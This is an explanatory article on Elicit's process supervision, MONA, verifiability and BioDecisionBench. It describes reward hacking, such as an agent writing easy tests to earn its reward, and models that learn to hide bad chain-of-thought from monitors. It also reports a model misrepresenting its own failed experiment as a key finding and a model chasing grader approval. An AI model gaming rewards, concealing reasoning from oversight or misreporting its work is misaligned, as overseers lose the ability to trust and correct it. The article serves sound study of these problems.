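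A method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses a different kind of gaming, in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. If passing the tests earns a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces writing easy tests. Under MONA, the later reward has no effect on the earlier step. A judge scores the tests by how useful they seem likely to be. The judge may do long research or a forecasting exercise first, but doesn't wait to see what happens.

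The idea got this name in January 2025 but is older. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* traces it through the writer Holden Karnofsky to Ought's essay and to Paul Christiano. The post's author needed a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to understand what he meant, and came away thinking that the approach is not meant to be a complete solution to safety. The agent can still fool the judge about a single step. It also can't learn a brilliant move whose value the judge doesn't see in advance, and finding such moves is one of the main attractions of training on outcomes.

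MONA also rules out step scores derived from outcomes, which many newer methods use. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that learned to find mistakes in maths solutions from 3,200 examples, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of locating errors, better than a specialized judge 18 times its size. This makes supervising steps far cheaper than collecting 800,000 human labels. But such a judge learns which steps tend to precede right answers, so if manipulation often led to success, it could learn to give manipulation high scores.

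Most of this evidence comes from maths, where people can usually agree on what an error is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists medicine, law and biology among the fields where nobody yet knew whether the benefits would carry over. Those fields are much closer to Elicit's work.

### Leaving the thoughts alone

Applying process supervision to a reasoning model's chain of thought can be risky. Researchers have found that penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them while it goes on behaving badly, so developers who train the thoughts to look good may lose their best warning of bad behavior. Labenz had recently come back from an event on AI systems that improve themselves, and he worried that plans for controlling them depended almost entirely on reading these thoughts.

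He suggested to Byun and Stuhlmüller that developers could let a model reason freely, then reward it for writing a separate, systematic account of its reasoning. DeepSeek had already done part of this. When training R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it scored both when training R1 to be harmless.

Labenz's suggestion keeps the private thoughts useful for monitoring, but it doesn't ensure that the public account is true. A model could guess its answer and then write a respectable derivation, because training rewards only the derivation. Developers could compare the derivation with the private thoughts, but most customers never see those thoughts.

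### What the founders think now

Stuhlmüller joked in 2026 that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they decided it was better to know that answers were right for the right reasons. He thinks their case for this has mostly held up, and cites the agents that had not read the 100 papers as evidence that models still don't learn good process. But he now considers it an open question whether to fix this by checking the process or by getting better at checking outputs.

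He guesses that AI labs put a lot of work into grading final outputs, including whether they look like expert reasoning, and little into grading the process itself. He stresses that he is speculating. He would like someone to take a model's forecast, hide the final number, and ask whether the sources and hypotheses the model considered should lead to a good forecast.

Elicit had much larger hopes in October 2023. It planned to demonstrate process-based systems so well that users would demand transparency, other companies would learn how to provide it, and AI labs would support them. It was betting on a future "where process-based systems dominate". If Stuhlmüller's guess is right, such systems do not dominate inside the labs. He sees the labs moving slightly in his direction by adding structured workflows around their models, but he did not credit Elicit's example. The April 2026 letter to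 investors listed process supervision as one of seven techniques.

Elicit criticized outcome training most directly in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Its essay *Against RL* called reinforcement learning "at best an intermediate step" towards safe superintelligence and at worst a very unsafe dead end. The essay used psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It argued that models had begun to use System 2 when they answered questions but still learned by System 1, because training applied the same simple kind of update to every example.

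Suppose Elicit launches a feature and few people use it. A person can ask whether the idea, the design or the software was at fault, and rule out some explanations because earlier user tests went well. The person learns a lot from one failure, including which beliefs not to change. Reinforcement learning would need many launches to learn as much. The essay advocated AI that learns by this kind of reflection, and suggested that a system could do so even if the language model inside it stayed the same.

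The essay did not offer a working method, and it predicted that reinforcement learning would have many more successes first. Elicit has since built its agents on models trained this way. A small company has to use the best models available, so this is not hypocritical, but Elicit now supervises the work of models whose training it had hoped to change. Its approach is also less opposed to the bitter lesson than the essay's title suggests. Labenz pointed out that Elicit has long wanted customers to be able to buy better results with more computing power, which is close to what Sutton recommended.

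### Words and continuous thoughts

This assumes that models will keep reasoning in words. They could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into text, which people in the field call "neuralese". Stuhlmüller hopes nobody gets this to work well. He would have expected it to succeed by now, because training everything together has so often worked best. He thinks people overlook what models gain from using separate words.

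Labenz wasn't sure that words were special. He said people may think in language only because it is all they have. When someone throws him a ball, he just catches it, and if he had a similar sense for how proteins fold, he would probably use that too.

Stuhlmüller's answer was error correction. If someone pronounces a word slightly wrong, the listener still hears the intended word, so the error doesn't carry forward. Digital computers similarly treat a slightly weak signal as a full 1, which he thinks is roughly why they replaced analog ones. In a long chain of continuous values, small errors could build up.

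He agreed that continuous representations might suit proteins. His argument is stronger for Elicit's kind of work, because a literature review can involve thousands of judgements that depend on one another, while catching a ball is a short task with an immediate result. But rounding to the nearest word only removes small distortions. If a model writes that a trial had a placebo group when it did not, the next step will receive that false sentence unchanged.

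## Checking reasoning when the answer cannot be verified

A reader could catch a false sentence about a placebo group by opening the trial's paper, but many of the questions Elicit's customers ask can't be settled by looking in one place. A task is hard to verify when nobody can easily check whether its answer is correct.

If a customer wants a program that copies the behaviour of an existing one, they can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and it doesn't matter how the model wrote the code. But if they ask whether any paper refutes a claim about a drug, they can check the answer by reading a paper only if the model finds one. A careless search could miss a paper that exists and give the same answer as a thorough search that found none. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that here "the proof is in the process". The model has to show that it followed a search strategy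 that would have found such a paper if one existed.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search is to find a refutation if one exists. Say the customer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5% (0.025 ÷ 0.525). If the search would find it only 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8).

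### Where checking is cheap

Stuhlmüller argues that AI advances fastest on tasks that are easy to verify and need no new ideas. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of a huge number of attempts, so it works best when checking an attempt takes almost no time or money. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that a task is easy to train on when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Company strategy meets almost none of these conditions, because the results take years and depend partly on luck, and a company can only try one strategy at a time.

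Mathematics fits the argument well. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions, checks them and keeps improving. It can look for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, because software can quickly check and measure any arrangement. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. General models have become strong at mathematics too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks. It trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, where checking is often easy as well, so ease of checking doesn't explain every difference between models.

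Some alignment research fits too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train deception and other faults out of a model, using public benchmarks to measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models ordinary office tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall benchmark index.

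A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported that the best models then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that involve judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

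Being able to measure results easily isn't always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This supports Stuhlmüller's condition about new ideas, but the cost of a failed attempt may matter too, since a training experiment costs far more than checking an arrangement of hexagons.

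### Whether the tasks or the models are the problem

A task may seem unverifiable only because current models are bad at it. If every attempt at a research project is hopeless, a detailed checklist can't separate better attempts from worse ones, so it is no use for training. Once models meet half the requirements, the same checklist becomes useful. Someone who asks only whether the work is usable will see no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

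Some evidence supports this view. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, in which people compare each AI result with a professional's. The share of projects where the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

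But these tasks, though expensive to check, can be checked by comparing the AI's drawing with the professional's. Elicit's strategy has no professional version to compare it with. Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest Claude "almost" a general intelligence and says its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

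### Evidence that comes with the answer

Stuhlmüller would like models to provide what he calls a certificate of reasoning, evidence that lets a reader check that the model reasoned suitably. It could include citations, a list of what the model examined, or an account of how its conclusion would change if an input were different. In mathematics, a formal proof does this job. He thinks other fields have nothing comparable partly because such certificates are too much work for people to write and people have limited insight into their own thinking.

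Tool calls, the recorded actions a model takes, provide part of a certificate even when the developer hides the chain of thought. Stuhlmüller gave the example of asking a model about a new paper. He can see which parts it opened, and if it never opened the methods section, he knows not to rely on its claims about conclusions that depend on the methods. A model can still misunderstand a section it opened, so the record is more useful for detecting skipped work than for confirming that the work was done well.

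Records can also link each result to its source. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger connecting 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. A reader can use such a ledger to catch an invented number, but it would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch, because the 22% figure was real but misinterpreted.

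Around 2021, Ought built a viewer called ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, because it expected the records of what language models did to grow too long for people to debug unaided. Byun said the team found that going through every step in a record in order was an inefficient way to find a problem, because it takes nearly as much work as doing the task again and "doesn't really scale".

She prefers to check the answer in other ways, such as by testing whether its claims are consistent and how much it changes when an assumption does. For example, a 2021 study found that cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day survived longer, and researchers eventually planned at least 13 randomized trials of the idea. According to *BioDecisionBench*, Elicit's August 2026 article about a test of reasoning in drug development, the company's agent found that the effect disappeared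 when the cut-off for "early" was moved from 3:48 to 3:18 p.m. A reader could follow every step of the original analysis without discovering that the result depended on the cut-off.

Software can run such checks on a large scale when researchers share their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles and test how sensitive those calculations were. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily overturn an article's conclusion, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

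### Why a useful check may be a poor reward

Elicit can use imperfect checks because it mostly uses models trained by others and only needs to catch some of their mistakes. Stuhlmüller expects much more trouble for anyone who trains a model on the same checks, because the model will "optimize pretty hard" against them. A model rewarded for avoiding contradictions could learn to make claims too vague to contradict anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains of something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the kind of behaviour to expect if Stuhlmüller is right.

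### Forecasts that are easy to push around

Byun wants Elicit to attach a confidence level to each claim so that readers can tell a settled finding from a disputed one. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 clinical trials a 30% chance of failing, about 30 should fail.

Labenz recalled that GPT-4 was quite well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Stuhlmüller thinks the numerical probabilities inside today's models are useless for gauging confidence and would rather ask a model to state its confidence. But he finds the stated figures unstable. A model might give a trial a 30% chance of failing, then raise the figure when a user asks whether it has considered how often trials fail on average. If the user points out that the molecule has little research behind it,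 the model may revise its forecast again. An expert would usually reply that they had already considered this.

A forecast should change in response to new information, but the average failure rate is hardly new to a model trained on reports of thousands of trials. If reminding the model of that rate is enough to change the forecast, a manager who wants the trial to go ahead can keep asking until the forecast is favorable. Labenz asked what sort of prompt has this effect. Stuhlmüller couldn't say, and added that the problem would be easier to fix if he could.

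Testing calibration requires waiting for the trials to finish, but anyone can test stability in minutes by asking the same question with different reminders and comparing the answers. This check is useful but limited, since a model that answered 30% for every trial would pass.

### World models

Stuhlmüller suspects that these forecasts change so easily because the model has no coherent picture of the situation. Elicit is trying to build one outside the language model, as an explicit representation of the evidence that people can inspect. He calls this a world model, though he isn't sure that is the best name.

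He needed one when a friend had cancer. He put several versions of the treatment question through Elicit's systematic review and still had about 5,000 papers after filtering. Some models can take in a million tokens (fragments of text) at once, but the full papers would total about 50 million, at roughly 10,000 tokens each. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about so much material even if it fit.

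The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized one alternative, in which the model keeps a private wiki, a folder of linked notes that it reorganizes as it reads. Stuhlmüller likes this as a start, but he wants a representation that can answer three kinds of question: what will probably happen to his friend (prediction), what would happen if the friend switched to immunotherapy (intervention), and how the friend would be now if he had switched a year ago (counterfactual).

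The research on treatment times shows why predictions are not enough. Patients who live near the hospital tend to get earlier appointments, and they also find it easier to get care in general. Researchers who study cause and effect would write the problem like this:

P(survival | early treatment) ≠ P(survival | do(early treatment))

The left side is the survival rate among patients who happened to be treated early, which includes any benefit of living near the hospital. The right side is the survival rate if the hospital gave everyone an early appointment, which would not change where anyone lives. To estimate the right side from hospital records, the world model has to include distance from the hospital as a possible cause of both early treatment and survival. A counterfactual needs more detail, because it changes only the treatment and keeps what is already known about one patient, such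 as how his tumour responded to chemotherapy.

A graph suits questions about mechanism because arrows can show the order of steps. For example, an antibody has to bind to its target before a cell releases some substance. For company planning, Stuhlmüller would rather have a spreadsheet of features, user numbers and margins over time. He might also want a diagram of which parts of the product depend on which others.

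Getting these representations to agree is difficult. If the diagram shows that a feature will be three months late, the revenue forecast in the spreadsheet should change too. Otherwise the model's answer will depend on whether it reads the diagram or the spreadsheet. Stuhlmüller said Elicit had not solved this. Solving it would make the answers consistent but not necessarily true, since a consistent model that left out distance would still overstate the effect of early appointments.

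### Planning with imagined futures

Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, published in May 2026, argued that better models will not automatically be better at helping people plan. A model has to plan to fix a large program, but that doesn't mean it can help a drug company choose the best 15 projects out of 80. By the essay's standard, a plan is good if the planner followed a process that one would expect to produce good plans. Such a process includes noticing what they don't know and deciding whether it is worth finding out.

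Elicit showed early tools for this. One uses language models and data to generate many scenarios for a mid-stage drug trial, with different rates of enrolment and dropout and different results from competitors. Another model then looks for plans that fail in some of these scenarios, which could expose a weakness the planners had missed. The tool is less reliable for estimating how likely the failure is, because the scenarios also come from language models, whose probabilities Stuhlmüller finds so unstable.

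Labenz wondered whether planning still matters when code is so cheap to produce that a company could build every feature and see what works. Byun replied that users have limited patience for bad features, and that a company can keep improving something that works without noticing a better option. Stuhlmüller pointed out that patients can usually join only one or two clinical trials, however many are available.

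### BioDecisionBench

Elicit built BioDecisionBench to measure this sort of judgement. It has 40 tasks, based on 26 cases in which reasoning about drug development went wrong. Three AI models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged every answer. For the question about treatment times, each checked the answer for 31 points, such as how large an effect would have to be to matter.

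Elicit's agent averaged 76.6%. The two general models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 68.7% and 66.3%, and three specialized science tools scored below 50%. When Elicit compared answers to the same task, its agent beat Claude 70.6% of the time and lost 15.6% of the time.

Elicit wrote both the tasks and the marking criteria, and had not published the full benchmark when it announced the results. Claude Opus 5 was both a judge and a contestant. If a model gives higher marks to answers that resemble its own, this would have helped Claude more than Elicit, unless Elicit's agent was also using Claude. The ranking may also be out of date, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since then.

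The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Because all 26 involve faulty reasoning, the benchmark favors answers that point out faults. It can't measure how often the same agent would talk a company out of developing a good drug.

Elicit's lead also depended on having a second model criticize the first model's draft answer, using guidance on common errors such as treating an observational study as proof of causation. The first model then rewrites the answer. In preliminary tests without this critique and revision, Elicit did no better than the other systems.

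This is only modest support for process supervision. The guidance is about how to reason, but the critic applies it to a finished draft, so the method is closer to reviewing an output than supervising the steps behind it. Elicit did not report how Claude or GPT performed with the same critic. If they improved as much, the advantage would come from a technique anyone can copy, and the rest of Elicit's structure would have added little to the score.

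### Whether people can tell that AI is helping

Byun expects AI to do the first draft of almost everything within a few years, leaving people to judge whether the result is good. Stuhlmüller ended the 2026 interview by warning that people may not notice when AI makes their decisions worse. A model can open new possibilities, but it can also pull someone towards an average answer or stop them from pursuing a promising idea.

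He had in mind an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. As the programmer Simon Willison noted in a post about the study, the participants estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

The slowdown is probably out of date, as Stuhlmüller acknowledged. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning participants and 4% for new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

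By November there was stronger evidence of faster work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

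The finding about self-assessment has held up better than the slowdown, and METR (2025) considered it the more robust lesson from the original experiment. It also undercuts Stuhlmüller's advice to introspect about whether AI is really helping, since the programmers misjudged its effect on work they had done themselves. METR could correct them by timing the tasks, but timing can't show whether an executive chose the right drug.

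The same problem affects public debate. Stuhlmüller thinks AI could make public reasoning better or worse, and that governments and large AI projects have yet to make the most important decisions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) explains why either trend might reinforce itself. People often choose the truth when they can see it clearly, but people who reason badly may not be able to tell which methods lead to it. The essay suggests testing whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with an AI. This test would not rely on their own impression of whether the AI had helped.
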